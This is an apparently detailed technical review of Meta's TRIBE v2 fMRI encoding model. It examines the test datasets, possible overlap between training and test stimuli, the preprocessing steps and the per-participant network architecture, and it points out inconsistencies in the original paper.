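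A university laboratory could probably assemble most of the training set, and perhaps all of it. Someone without an academic affiliation could start with the spoken stories today, but would have much more trouble getting the exact video files for the *Friends* episodes and films that account for 59% of the training hours.

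## The datasets kept back for testing

The 695 people in Meta's test data took part in four studies that researchers ran in Britain, the United States, China and France.

| Dataset | What people saw or heard | Scanner | Participants' language | Minutes per person | People per film or story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database (NNDb) | One of ten feature films | 1.5 tesla | English | 91–148 | 6–20 |
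| Le Petit Prince | An audiobook | 3 tesla | English, Chinese or French | 94–99 | 28–49 |
| Narratives | One or more spoken stories | 3 tesla | English | 27 on average | 16–82 |
| Human Connectome Project (HCP) | Film clips | 7 tesla | English | 61 | 176 |

Tesla is the unit for the strength of the scanner's magnet, and a stronger magnet makes the BOLD signal larger relative to the noise. The last column matters because Meta's main test compares the model's prediction with the average response of everyone who saw or heard the same thing.

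### Ten feature films

When Aliko and colleagues built the NNDb at University College London, no public dataset combined many people, long recordings and a variety of films. *A naturalistic neuroimaging database for understanding the brain using ecological stimuli* describes how they scanned 86 people aged 18 to 58 while each watched one whole film. The ten films, each from a different genre, include *Back to the Future*, *Pulp Fiction* and the documentary *Citizenfour*. All the participants were native English speakers. None had seen their film before, because a repeat viewing might change how brain regions work together.

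Twenty people watched *500 Days of Summer*, 18 watched *Citizenfour*, and six watched each of the other eight films. Multiplying each film's running time by its number of viewers gives a total of 160.6 hours, which matches the figure in Meta's table.

The scanner could not run for more than an hour at a time, so staff usually paused the film every 40 to 50 minutes, during a scene without dialogue. Some participants' recordings are missing up to a second of brain data at each pause, from when the film was still playing. Aliko and colleagues logged these gaps and shifted the recordings to realign them with the film.

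d'Ascoli and colleagues give the wrong scanner for this dataset. Both their table and their text have 3 tesla, but the machine was a 1.5-tesla Siemens Avanto. *Unveiling the functional specialisation of human white matter circuits with naturalistic stimuli*, which reuses some of the recordings, also gives 1.5 tesla. The mistake doesn't change any of Meta's calculations, but it hides one possible reason for a low score on this dataset, which is that the recordings come from the weakest magnet of the eight.

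### One book in three languages

Most fMRI studies of natural speech use a single language. *Le Petit Prince multilingual naturalistic fMRI corpus* (Li, Bhattasali and colleagues, 2022) covers three, so that researchers can look for what the brain's responses to different languages have in common. The team scanned 49 English speakers at Cornell University, 35 Chinese speakers at Jiangsu Normal University and 28 French speakers at NeuroSpin, a research centre near Paris. Each person listened to all of Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince* in their native language.

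The audiobook was divided into nine sections of about ten minutes, with four comprehension questions after each. The English speakers answered 89.5% of the questions correctly and the Chinese speakers 86.4%, so both groups were following the story. The experimenters wrote the French speakers' answers on paper and later lost them.

d'Ascoli and colleagues describe six of their eight datasets individually, but not this one or Narratives, and they never mention that it has three languages. Their table shows that they used all three. It lists 4.8 hours of audio, which is the length of the English, Chinese and French recordings together:

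$$94 + 99 + 97 = 290\ \text{minutes} \approx 4.8\ \text{hours}$$

Of these 112 people, 63 heard speech in a language that is not in any of the training recordings. A single score for the whole dataset mixes a test on new people with a test on new languages, so separate scores for each language would be more informative.

Li and colleagues warn against pooling the three language groups, because the same words don't arrive at the same moments in the three recordings. Meta therefore has to calculate a separate group-average response for each language, which leaves 28 to 49 people in each.

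The English and Chinese speakers also saw three of the book's drawings during the first section, for a total of 50 seconds, or under 1% of the recording. Meta's table lists no video for this dataset, so the model presumably predicted those responses without the pictures.

### Stories from Princeton

The Narratives collection combines seven years of experiments by two laboratories at Princeton University. Nastase, Liu and colleagues (2021) report 345 participants and 27 stories, lasting about 3 to 56 minutes, in *The “Narratives” fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension*. All participants were fluent in English, though not all were native speakers. Two 3-tesla Siemens scanners recorded their brain activity as they listened to the stories.

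The speech is more varied than in the Texas recordings that Meta used for training. It includes a 1956 science-fiction broadcast, a J. D. Salinger story read by an actor, and stories told live on stage. In two unscripted recordings, a person in a scanner recalls an episode of *Merlin* or *Sherlock*.

Some of the original experiments tested how a listener's expectations change the brain's response. In one, forty people heard the same recording of the Salinger story "Pretty Mouth and Green My Eyes". Beforehand, half read a passage implying that the main character was having an affair, and the other half read that the character's friend was being paranoid. A model that receives only the sound and the transcript has to predict the same response for both groups, so it can't account for any difference between them. The *Merlin* and *Sherlock* recordings have the same problem, because half the listeners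 had already watched the episode.

Meta used 678 of the collection's 891 recordings, from 321 of its 345 people. d'Ascoli and colleagues don't explain the selection or list the stories they kept. Nastase and colleagues recommend leaving out certain low-quality scans. They also advise against studying how people follow a narrative with two versions of one story in which the sentences are out of order. If Meta took this advice, it would explain some of the missing recordings.

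### Film clips in a stronger scanner

Participants in the Human Connectome Project watched 14 short clips from different films, plus a montage, although d'Ascoli and colleagues write that they "watched a full movie". *Vicarious body maps bridge vision and touch in the human brain*, a study that uses the same recordings, describes clips of 1 to 4.3 minutes joined into four videos, two with clips from independent films and two with clips from Hollywood films. The word "REST" appeared on an otherwise empty screen for 20 seconds before each clip and after the last one. All four videos ended with the same 83-second montage, which consists of snippets lasting one to three seconds, according to *Inter-subject correlations and their behavioral associations vary across movies*.

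That study gives the 14 main clips an average length of 3.43 minutes. Adding four showings of the montage and 22 rest periods gives the length of the whole recording:

$$(14 \times 3.43) + \left(4 \times \tfrac{83}{60}\right) + \left(22 \times \tfrac{20}{60}\right) \approx 60.9\ \text{minutes}$$

Meta's table lists 178.7 hours for 176 people, which is also 60.9 minutes each. That hour therefore includes about seven minutes of rest and three repeat showings of the montage, leaving about 49 minutes of distinct footage.

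The HCP videos are in one respect an easier test than the NNDb films, because TRIBE v2 processes only 100 seconds of a stimulus at a time. A viewer's response to a scene in a feature film may depend on something that happened an hour earlier, which the model can't use. The HCP clips last about three minutes each, so they contain much less earlier material that the model can't use.

The participants were healthy adults aged 22 to 35, scanned at the University of Minnesota. They watched two videos on one day and two on another, according to *Fractal-Based Analysis of fMRI BOLD Signal During Naturalistic Viewing Conditions*. The 7-tesla scanner recorded the whole brain once a second in voxels 1.6 millimetres wide. NNDb voxels are twice as wide, so each has eight times the volume.

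Other studies of these recordings also help with the conflicting head counts in Meta's paper, which gives 176 in the table and 167 in the text. *A conserved node degree-based backbone and flexible hub organization of brain connectome* supports the table, reporting that 176 of the 184 people in the 7-tesla group completed all four film recordings. *A function-based mapping of sensory integration along the cortical hierarchy* used 167 people, those who had completed the four film recordings and two sets of scans at rest. Meta could have taken 167 from a description of that smaller group, so the number may not be a simple swap of digits.

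d'Ascoli and colleagues also describe HCP as the dataset with "the most repetitions of each stimulus". Each person saw the main clips only once, so the phrase makes sense only if it counts the 176 viewers as repetitions.

### Why Meta tested on the wide datasets

d'Ascoli and colleagues give two reasons for training on the deep datasets and testing on the wide ones. The first is that deep data produce better models. They cite a 2023 paper on language encoding models by Antonello, Vaidya and Huth for this, and don't report training TRIBE v2 on wide data to compare. The claim is plausible, since most of the wide datasets add many hours of scanning but few hours of new material. It is less obvious for the NNDb, whose 19.4 hours of film would have added almost a quarter to the roughly 85 hours of distinct material in the training data.

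Their second reason is that a reliable group-average response requires many people. Suppose that two people's responses to the same film correlate at $\rho$ in some part of the brain, and that everything they don't share is independent noise. The average of $N$ people's responses then correlates with the underlying shared response at

$$\sqrt{\frac{N\rho}{1 + (N-1)\rho}}$$

For $N = 2$, this is the same formula as the noise ceiling for TRIBE v1. The next table uses an invented correlation of 0.1 between any two people.

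| People in the average | Example | Correlation with the shared response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single viewer | 0.32 |
| 6 | Eight of the NNDb films | 0.63 |
| 20 | *500 Days of Summer* | 0.83 |
| 49 | *The Little Prince* in English | 0.92 |
| 176 | HCP clips | 0.98 |

A model that predicted the shared response perfectly would score only 0.63 against an average of six people. The second reason therefore applies very well to HCP but much less well to most of the NNDb, since those eight films account for 60% of its scanning hours. Aliko and colleagues considered six people the minimum for comparing viewers of the same film.

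The different averages also make scores hard to compare between datasets. HCP has the strongest magnet and the most people per clip, so the same model would probably score higher there than on the NNDb even if it predicted the shared response equally well in both.

### Whether the test material is new

The test recordings come from different people, laboratories and scanners than the training recordings. Because the data are anonymised, an overlap in volunteers can't be ruled out, but the studies recruited in different cities and there is no sign of one.

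d'Ascoli and colleagues kept the validation stimuli separate from the training stimuli, but they don't say they did so for the four test datasets. They also don't mention looking for films or stories that two studies might share, so readers would need to check further to know whether the test stimuli are new.

The most likely place for an overlap is *The Moth*, the source of most of the stories in the Texas training data. At least five of the Narratives stories were also told at *The Moth* or on its radio programme:

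| Story in Narratives | Storyteller | Length |
|---|---|---|
| "Pie Man" | Jim O'Grady | 7:02 |
| "Slumlord" | Jack Hitt | 15:03 |
| "Reach for the Stars One Small Step at a Time" | Richard Garriott | 13:45 |
| "It's Not the Fall that Gets You" | Andy Christie | 9:07 |
| "I Knew You Were Black" | Carol Daniel | 13:20 |

Nastase and colleagues identify the first four as *Moth* recordings, and *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* identifies the fifth as one too. None of the five is among the 27 stories that all eight Texas participants heard, and none of those 27 shares a storyteller with the five. A complete check would also need to cover the 57 extra stories that three of the participants heard, whose titles LeBel and colleagues list in a supplement. In the worst case, all five stories would be in both datasets, and the overlap would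 be 58 minutes of audio, about a fifth of what Meta used from Narratives.

Even without a shared story, this part of the test is close to the training material. In both datasets, one speaker tells a true story in English to a live audience, often for the same programme. Good predictions for "Slumlord" would show that the model works for new listeners and new words, but not that it works for a new kind of speech. *The Little Prince* in Chinese is a much harder test.

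Narratives may also overlap with *Friends*, which makes up about half of the training hours. One set of recordings in Narratives uses eight three-minute stories based on television series and films, including one based on *Friends*. D'Ascoli and colleagues don't specify whether they used this set. If they did, the overlap is minor, because the participants heard a short narrative, not a scene from the series.

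None of the ten NNDb films is among the four that the Montréal participants watched. The HCP clips last 4.3 minutes at most, so even if one came from a training film, the shared footage would last only a few minutes. Some of the online clips in the two silent training datasets could in principle also appear in the HCP montage, but the montage lasts only 83 seconds.

The remaining overlap is in the pretrained AI models that supply TRIBE v2's features. *The Little Prince* is one of the most widely translated books in the world, and its text was very likely in the language model's training data. The scripts of well-known films may have been too. This could make the features for those stimuli unusually good, but it doesn't give the pretrained models any information about how people's brains responded, because Meta left those models unchanged while it trained TRIBE v2 on brain recordings.

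### A further comparison with controlled tasks

All four test datasets use films or speech. To find out whether TRIBE v2 also works for conventional experiments, Meta compared the model's predictions with results from Individual Brain Charting (IBC), a French project whose participants are not among the 720.

IBC has scanned the same small group of people since its early years, in one 3-tesla scanner at NeuroSpin. *Individual Brain Charting* (Ponce, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the fifth release of the data, which brings the total to as much as 40 hours per person, with a target of 50. The participants spent those hours on 67 separate tasks instead of watching long films. In one task, they judge which way a walking figure made of dots is facing. In others, they find their way around a virtual environment or decide whether a statement about arithmetic is true.

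Researchers analyse such tasks using contrasts, which subtract the brain's response in one condition from its response in another. For example, subtracting the response to other pictures from the response to faces gives a map of the areas that respond more strongly to faces. The 67 tasks provide 530 contrasts. For each one, Meta could compare the map from the volunteers' recordings with the map TRIBE v2 predicted for the same pictures or sentences.

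FaceBody, one of the tasks that Meta chose, is new in the fifth release. Nine people completed it, in four runs of just under eight minutes each. Nine is few people to average over compared with the wide datasets, but each condition appears many times, and averaging over the repetitions also reduces noise.

IBC is a harder test than the wide datasets because nobody in the training data did anything like most of these tasks. The one exception is a contrast between speech and other sounds in a film. D'Ascoli and colleagues could not download the film that the volunteers had watched, so they gave the model segments of the Algonauts videos, most of which it had trained on. The measured map still came from new people, but the result is weaker evidence that the model can handle new stimuli.

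## Converting the recordings to a common format

The eight datasets differ in their reference brains, voxel sizes, signal units and repetition times. One network can learn from all of them only if each numbered location is roughly the same place in the brain in every recording. Meta therefore converted every recording to the same set of locations, with one value per second at each location.

CortexLab, a third-party software package that contains a copy of Meta's code, gives the dimensions of one Courtois NeuroMod recording. The original file covers a box of 76 × 90 × 71 voxels, which the scanner measured 592 times over 14.7 minutes, once every 1.49 seconds. The file holds about 287 million numbers, although many of the voxels lie outside the brain. The converted recording has 29,286 locations and about 882 time points, or about 26 million numbers, which the network learns to predict.

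### Why one fMRIPrep run was unfeasible

d'Ascoli and colleagues would ideally have run all eight datasets through fMRIPrep with the same settings. fMRIPrep is a free program that prepares raw scans for analysis. Conrod Lab's *Derivatives*, a documentation page from a research group that uses it, lists its main steps, which include aligning the scans with a standard brain, correcting distortions and estimating sources of noise.

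The program expects files that follow the Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS), a standard for naming and organising scans and for recording details such as the repetition time. Some of the eight datasets don't follow BIDS or have missing details, so processing them all in a single run wasn't feasible. d'Ascoli and colleagues don't name these datasets, but Wen2017 is a likely example. The loading code in CortexLab has to try two spellings of the dataset's file names. A programmer also warns in a comment against relying on the repetition time stored in the files, so the code sets it to two seconds instead.

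Meta took seven of the datasets as the original researchers had processed them, already aligned with a standard template, or reference brain. Software stretches and squeezes each person's scan to match the template, so that the same coordinates refer to roughly the same anatomy in everyone. Meta ran fMRIPrep itself only on Lebel2023, presumably because the processed files from LeBel and colleagues use a custom alignment and selection of voxels.

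Before conversion, the recordings were in three templates. The paper gives the template for six of the datasets, and CortexLab gives it for Narratives and Le Petit Prince.

| Template | Training datasets | Hours | Test datasets | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNI152NLin2009cAsym | Courtois NeuroMod, BOLD Moments, Lebel2023 | 416.4 | Narratives | 146.6 |
| MNI152NLin6Asym | Wen2017 | 35.2 | HCP | 178.7 |
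| Colin27 | None | 0 | NNDb, Le Petit Prince | 340.8 |

The two MNI152 templates are different averages of 152 people's brains, while Colin27 is an average of 27 scans of one man. About 92% of the training hours use the same template, compared with 22% of the test hours. Half of the test hours use Colin27, which is absent from the training data. Any mismatch between templates that remains after the conversion would therefore affect the test scores more than the validation scores.

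### Projection onto the cortical surface

Two points on opposite sides of a fold in the cortex can be close together in space but far apart along the surface. A surface model represents the cortex as a mesh of triangles, whose corners are called vertices. Meta used fsaverage5, a coarse version of the standard fsaverage mesh. Fsaverage5 has 10,242 vertices in each hemisphere, and the full version has 163,842.

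d'Ascoli and colleagues worked out where the inner and outer surfaces of the fsaverage cortex lie within each of the three templates. At every vertex they centred a ball with a radius of 3 mm halfway between the two surfaces, and averaged the signal inside it. Repeating this for each measurement turns a series of three-dimensional images into 20,484 time series.

This step gives recordings from different templates and with different voxel sizes the same locations. How much detail it costs depends on the original voxels. The ball has a volume of 113 cubic millimetres, which can be compared with the voxel sizes at which the scanners recorded:

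| Dataset | Voxel width | Number of voxels that would fill the ball |
|---|---|---|
| HCP | 1.6 mm | 28 |
| BOLD Moments | 2.5 mm | 7 |
| NNDb | 3.2 mm | 3.5 |
| Wen2017 | 3.5 mm | 2.6 |

Conversion removes much of the fine detail that HCP's 7-tesla scanner captured, but little from Wen2017, whose recordings had little fine detail to begin with. But averaging over more voxels also removes more of the noise.

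The ball is also 6 mm across, while the cortex is usually only 2 to 4 mm thick, so the ball takes in some white matter or fluid. In a narrow fold, it can reach the cortex on the other side. Neighbouring vertices on fsaverage5 are only about 3 mm apart, so their balls overlap and their signals are partly the same. The extra cortical locations in TRIBE v2 add less independent detail than they would if the balls didn't overlap.

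fMRIPrep can align brains more precisely by reconstructing each person's own cortical surface and matching its folds to fsaverage. According to CortexLab, the BOLD Moments recordings are also available in this form, but Meta started from the version in the MNI152 template. This makes the processing more consistent across datasets, though it matches people's cortical folds less exactly.

CortexLab's code differs from the paper in two ways. When its projection step is set to find the cortex within a template, it always loads the MNI152NLin2009cAsym surfaces, whichever template the recording is in. Its notes on Lebel2023 also list a different preprocessing program (DeepPrep) and a different template (MNI152NLin6Asym) from those in the paper. Either difference could shift the sampling points slightly. However, CortexLab's developers may have changed the code, and the notes may be out of date,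 since the folder of processed Lebel2023 files has "fmriprep" in its name.

### Extraction of the deeper voxels

The structures below the cortex are solid lumps, so Meta left their data as voxels. It used the Harvard-Oxford atlas, a map of brain structures on a grid of 2 mm voxels, to select the 8,802 voxels that belong to eight structures. These structures include the amygdala, the thalamus and the hippocampus, which is important for memory.

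One of the eight, the lateral ventricles, is a pair of fluid-filled cavities. They contain no neurons, and signal changes there mostly come from pulse, breathing, head movement and neighbouring tissue. The ventricles were probably included because Meta's *Source code for neuralset.extractors.neuro* starts with every structure in the atlas and removes only the cortex, the white matter, the brain stem and the background.

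Putting every recording on the same 2 mm grid removes differences in voxel size. But the code doesn't warp one template to fit another, so a voxel near the edge of the amygdala may fall inside it in one dataset and just outside it in another. The selection discards the brain stem, and the atlas doesn't cover the cerebellum, so TRIBE v2 makes no predictions for either.

### Z-scoring, detrending and resampling

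Each location now has a time series, but the series still differ in their units and sampling intervals. *NeuralSet* (King, Bel and colleagues, 2026) describes the Python package that Meta's code uses for the remaining steps. According to Meta's documentation page *neuralset.extractors.neuro.FmriExtractor*, the package first projects the data, then cleans the signal, then resamples it.

An fMRI scanner reports signal strength in arbitrary units, and a value of 1,000 on one machine has no fixed relation to 1,000 on another. Meta therefore z-scored each time series within each session. Nilearn, the brain imaging library that does the calculation, defines this as shifting a series to a mean of zero and scaling it to a variance of one:

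$$z(t) = \frac{x(t) - \bar{x}}{s}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the series and $s$ its standard deviation. Without this step, recordings with large numbers would dominate training, because the network learns by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the measurements.

Z-scoring discards the average level of activity, so the network can't learn that one episode of *Friends* produced a stronger response overall than another. It also removes differences in how strongly locations respond. A vertex whose signal is almost all noise has the same variance as one that follows the soundtrack closely, and the two count equally in training. Nilearn also offers percent signal change, which would have kept more of these differences.

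Detrending removes slow drift in the scanner's signal, which often rises or falls over several minutes as the hardware warms or the person's head settles. The amount of drift varies between scanners and sessions. The paper doesn't specify the detrending method, but NeuralSet's default is to fit a straight line to each series and subtract it. This only partly removes drift that follows a curve. It also removes any real change in brain activity that builds up steadily during a recording, such as a response to growing tension in a story or the effect of the listener growing tired.

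The repetition time is 1.49 seconds for Courtois NeuroMod, 1.75 for BOLD Moments, and 2 for both Lebel2023 and Wen2017. Meta resampled all the recordings to one value per second by drawing a straight line between each pair of neighbouring measurements and reading off the value at every whole second.

The next table shows the first two of these steps applied to five invented measurements from one vertex. The mean is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 10.

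| Time (seconds) | Scanner value | Z-score | Fitted line | Detrended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 986 | −1.4 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| 1.49 | 998 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.98 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.47 | 1,002 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 5.96 | 1,014 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The original values only rise. Subtracting the line leaves a smaller pattern that goes up, down and up again. Real drift is much slower, but the arithmetic is the same.

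Resampling then gives the values at whole seconds. Second 1 is 1/1.49, or 67%, of the way from the first measurement to the second:

$$-0.2 + 0.67 \times (0.4 - (-0.2)) \approx 0.20$$

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.01 | −0.27 | −0.19 |

The peak shrank from 0.4 to 0.26 because it fell between two whole seconds. Resampling also creates values without adding information. An hour of Lebel2023 goes from 1,800 measurements to 3,600 values, and every other value is the average of its two neighbours. HCP already has one measurement per second, so it needs no extra values.

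The example z-scores the recordings and then detrends them, as in the paper. NeuralSet does both in one call to Nilearn, which detrends first. The order changes only the scale of the final values, so it doesn't affect correlations.

### A five-second shift for the blood response

The last step pairs each value with the right moment of the film or story. D'Ascoli and colleagues shifted the recordings by five seconds relative to the stimuli to allow for the delay in the BOLD response. In the example, the network would have to predict the value at second 5, −0.19, from what the person saw and heard around second 0.

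The audio and words must be aligned with the fMRI recording from the start, so the loading code for Lebel2023 starts them ten seconds into the recording, after the opening silence.

The shift is the same for all eight datasets, so it doesn't remove any differences between them. It saves the network from learning a delay that is already known. The true delay varies between people and between parts of the brain, but the network can account for some of this variation because it receives 100 seconds of the stimulus at once.

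The end of each 100-second window is an exception. To predict second 100, the network receives the stimulus only up to second 95, although the blood response to an event at second 97 has already begun by then. For about the last three seconds of each window, the network therefore lacks a little of the relevant stimulus.

### How drift can raise a score

d'Ascoli and colleagues found that without detrending, the network could exploit slow drift to raise its encoding score in parts of the brain that are otherwise hard to predict. The problem was most noticeable in Wen2017 and Lebel2023, where the drift is particularly strong.

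Pearson's $r$ rewards any prediction that rises and falls with the measured signal, whatever the cause. In the worked example, a model that ignored the stimulus and predicted a straight upward line would score 0.95 before detrending and zero afterwards. A much weaker drift is enough to matter, because a model that predicts only the drift scores the square root of the drift's share of the variance. If drift accounts for 4% of the variance at a vertex, the score is

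$$\sqrt{0.04} = 0.20$$

That is close to TRIBE v1's winning average in the Algonauts contest, although the model would have learned only that the scanner's signal tends to rise.

This can only happen if the drift tends to go in the same direction from one recording to the next, and if the network has some way to tell early from late. d'Ascoli and colleagues attribute the problem to the long window but don't explain the mechanism. There are several possibilities:

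- The network receives a code for each position in the window, so it could learn that the signal is usually higher at the end of a window than at the start. Over 100 seconds of an eight-minute Wen2017 recording, a steady drift covers about a fifth of its full range.
- The five-second shift leaves the first window of every recording without any stimulus for its first five seconds, which marks it as the first. The silence around each Lebel2023 story could give away the start and the end in the same way.
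- For each word, the language model also receives up to 1,024 of the words before it. At 150 words a minute that is nearly seven minutes of speech, so the features could reveal how far a story has progressed.

A conventional encoding model that uses only the last eight seconds or so of the stimulus has fewer such clues. Keeping the validation stories separate from the training stories doesn't help, because a new story recorded on the same scanner can drift in the same way. fMRIPrep doesn't help either, because it estimates sources of noise but leaves researchers to remove them from the signal.

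d'Ascoli and colleagues report that detrending significantly lowered the scores, but they consider the lower scores a better guide to how useful the model is. The lower scores are worth accepting because a researcher who uses TRIBE v2 to plan an experiment wants to predict how the brain will respond to a stimulus, not scanner drift. The paper doesn't report how far the scores fell or in which regions.

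The Algonauts organisers did not detrend their data, and d'Ascoli and colleagues list only z-scoring for TRIBE v1. Scores for the two versions are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same participants. Any curved drift that linear detrending did not remove could still raise TRIBE v2's scores a little. One way to check is to test how well a model can predict the detrended signal from only the time since the start of the recording.

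### Differences that remain

Even after brains are aligned by anatomy, the same location can have different functions in different people. For example, a patch of cortex that responds strongly to faces varies in size and position from person to person. A vertex near its edge may respond to faces in one participant and to something else in another, even if both brains match the template perfectly. TRIBE v2 can account for these differences because it has separate final weights for each training participant.

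The scanner also affects how much noise a recording contains. Z-scoring gives NNDb and HCP recordings the same variance, but more of the variance in the NNDb recordings is noise, so scores on the two datasets still aren't comparable.

The original researchers' choices about head movement, noise removal and smoothing also remain in the data. Smoothing blurs each image to reduce noise. NeuralSet adds none by default, so a dataset that was already smoothed stays blurrier than the others. This is a limited problem in training, because the three datasets processed with fMRIPrep supply 92% of the hours. The test recordings come from a wider mix of pipelines, so a low zero-shot score could partly reflect how another laboratory processed its scans.

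## Training one network on 25 brains

TRIBE v2 combines a large shared network with a separate output layer for each of the 25 training participants. The shared network turns a film or story into 1,152 numbers per time step, and each participant's output layer turns those numbers into predicted activity at 20,484 points on that person's cortex. d'Ascoli and colleagues call the set of output layers the subject block. They also trained an extra output layer, the unseen-subject layer, which isn't tied to any participant and predicts a typical response.

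A separate network apparently predicts the 8,802 deeper voxels. The paper describes the targets as either the cortical vertices or the deeper voxels, and Meta's code has a training script for each.

### From a scene to 1,152 numbers

Suppose the network has to predict one participant's response to 100 seconds of *Friends*. Three pretrained models, whose weights Meta left unchanged, first convert the scene into features:

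- Llama 3.2, a language model with about three billion weights, reads each word of the transcript together with the words before it.
- Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0, a speech model, processes the soundtrack in chunks of up to 60 seconds.
- V-JEPA 2, a video model, receives the previous four seconds of the picture as 64 frames, and does so again every half-second.

Meta puts all three sets of features on the same grid of two time steps per second, so the window has 200 steps. If several words overlap the same half-second, Meta adds their features together.

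V-JEPA 2 divides the picture into patches and computes features for each. Meta averages these features over the patches to keep the data manageable, which discards information about where things are on the screen. A face on the left then produces similar averaged features to a face on the right. d'Ascoli and colleagues expect this to hurt predictions in the early visual areas, which are laid out like a map of the visual field.

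Meta divides the many layers of each pretrained model into groups and averages within each group. The configuration file that Meta posted with the trained model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, appears to select only the upper half of the layers, in two groups. The paper says grouping the layers keeps both low-level and high-level information, but leaving out the lower half probably loses some of the low-level information.

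A learned projection then reduces each modality (text, audio or video) to 384 numbers, and Meta joins the three sets end to end. The feature sizes below come from a third-party conversion of the released model, also on Hugging Face.

| Stage | Numbers per time step | Who shares the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 features | 6,144 | Everyone (not trained on brain data) |
| Wav2Vec-BERT features | 2,048 | Everyone (not trained on brain data) |
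| V-JEPA 2 features | 2,816 | Everyone (not trained on brain data) |
| Projection to 3 × 384 | 1,152 | Everyone |
| Transformer | 1,152 | Everyone |
| Output layer | 20,484 | Nobody: one layer per person |

### Combining information across time

The projected numbers mostly describe one moment, while the BOLD response depends on what happened over many seconds. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, combines the numbers from different moments. In each of its eight layers, every time step takes in a weighted mixture of information from the other steps in the window. Eight "attention heads" per layer compute different mixtures in parallel. The network also receives a code for each step's position, so its output can depend on whether something happened two seconds ago or twenty.

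A conventional encoding model gives each feature a fixed weight at each delay, but the transformer's weights depend on the content. A burst of laughter could therefore get more weight after a silence than in a noisy scene. After the last layer, Meta averages the 200 steps in pairs to get one value per second, the same rate as the converted recordings.

The released configuration doesn't restrict the transformer to earlier time steps, so its prediction for second 20 can also draw on second 80. A brain can't respond to a scene it hasn't seen yet, but later material can help the network identify the kind of scene it is processing.

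### A separate output layer for each person

The output layer is a plain weighted sum. For person $s$ and vertex $v$, the predicted signal at time $t$ is

$$\hat{y}_{s,v}(t) = b_{s,v} + \sum_{k=1}^{1152} w_{s,k,v}\,h_k(t)$$

where $h_k(t)$ is the $k$-th number from the transformer, $w_{s,k,v}$ is that person's weight for it and $b_{s,v}$ is a constant. Training reduces the mean squared error, the average of $(\hat{y} - y)^2$ over all vertices and seconds, where $y$ is the measured signal. A window from one participant changes the shared network and that participant's output layer, and leaves the other 24 layers as they were.

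This is how the model copes with brains that match anatomically but not functionally. Suppose that only two of the transformer's numbers matter, one for faces with a value of 1 and one for speech with a value of 0.5. At the same vertex, one person might have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another 0.2 and 0.7. The predictions are then

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95 \qquad 0.2 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.55$$

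for the same scene.

The paper also describes a subject embedding, a learned code for each participant that Meta adds to the transformer's input so that it could process the same scene differently for different people. The released configuration turns this embedding off, so the transformer produces the same 1,152 outputs for everyone who watches a scene, and all individual differences have to come from the final weighted sum.

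The output layers are large. With the shapes in the paper, the number of weights for one person is

$$1{,}152 \times 20{,}484 \approx 23.6\ \text{million}$$

and for 25 people it is 590 million. The trainable shared part has only about 133 million, so around four-fifths of the weights that Meta trained belong to individual participants.

It would be hard to train a whole network on one participant's data if they spent only a few hours in the scanner. After validation data is set aside, each BOLD Moments participant has about 4.6 hours of recordings, or 16,700 one-second values per vertex. Each *Friends* viewer has about 218,000 values per vertex, if Meta held back a tenth of the data. In the shared design, everyone's recordings train the transformer, so a participant's own data have to fit only the 1,152 weights per vertex.

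The unseen-subject layer depends on the common format because it has one set of weights for everybody. The individual layers would work even if vertex 5,000 were in a different place in every brain, since each person has separate weights for it.

### Training on silent films and podcasts

Only the Courtois NeuroMod recordings include picture, sound and speech. When a dataset lacks a modality, the code in CortexLab fills the 384 places for that modality with zeros. A network trained mostly on *Friends* might perform poorly when a modality is missing. It might also learn to rely on the transcript instead of the soundtrack, since both contain the same words.

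Meta's remedy is modality dropout. During training it replaces each modality with zeros with a probability of 0.3, and draws again if all three would disappear. The chance that a *Friends* window keeps its sound and transcript but loses its picture, like a podcast, is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{1 - 0.3^3} \approx 15\%$$

The same calculation gives 6% for the picture alone, like a silent film, and 35% for all three modalities together.

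This mixes the datasets more than their separate designs suggest. Excluding validation data, each pass would include about 41 hours of *Friends* and films and 43 hours of the Texas stories, all with sound and transcript but no picture. The shared network therefore learns about listening without a picture from both groups. However, the *Friends* viewers did see the picture, so part of their measured response in those windows comes from images the network isn't given.

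The rule against removing every input matters most for Wen2017, which has only video. CortexLab's masking function lacks this rule, so the network would receive no input in 30% of the Wen2017 windows and could do little better than predict zero for them. Those windows would waste training time but wouldn't teach the network anything false about vision. CortexLab's developers may have changed this part of Meta's code.

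Modality dropout helps less with the BOLD Moments soundtracks, which the participants never heard. The released configuration supports the suspicion that Meta used them, because it extracts audio from video files and lists no exception for this dataset. Under the paper's rule, dropout would remove the soundtrack from only about 28% of the windows.

### An output layer for nobody in particular

A researcher planning an experiment usually wants to know how people in general will respond, but the model has no output layer for volunteers who haven't been scanned. Meta prepared for this with subject dropout, in which each training window has a 0.1 probability of going through the unseen-subject layer instead of its participant's own.

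When subject dropout is switched on, TRIBE v2's code creates one more set of weights than there are participants, so Meta's 25 participants need 26 output layers. Docs.rs' *tribev2 0.0.2*, a third-party version of the model in the programming language Rust, quotes the Python code that does this. Facebook Research's documentation for this part of the code, *neuraltrain.models.common.SubjectLayers*, describes the extra layer as a shared "dropout subject".

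The mean squared error pushes the extra layer towards an average. Suppose that four people watch the same moment of *Friends* and one vertex gives 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4. The layer has to make one prediction for all four. Predicting the mean, 0.4, gives a total squared error of

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 + (-0.2)^2 + (-0.8)^2 = 1.36$$

Copying the first person's 1.2 would give 3.92. Learning one person's noise also does little to help the layer, because the other people don't share it.

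If about 400 hours are available for fitting, the unseen-subject layer receives about 40 hours in each pass through the data. A *Friends* viewer's own layer receives about 54 hours, and a BOLD Moments participant's about 4. The selection is random in each pass, so the unseen-subject layer would receive about 79% of the windows at least once over 15 passes.

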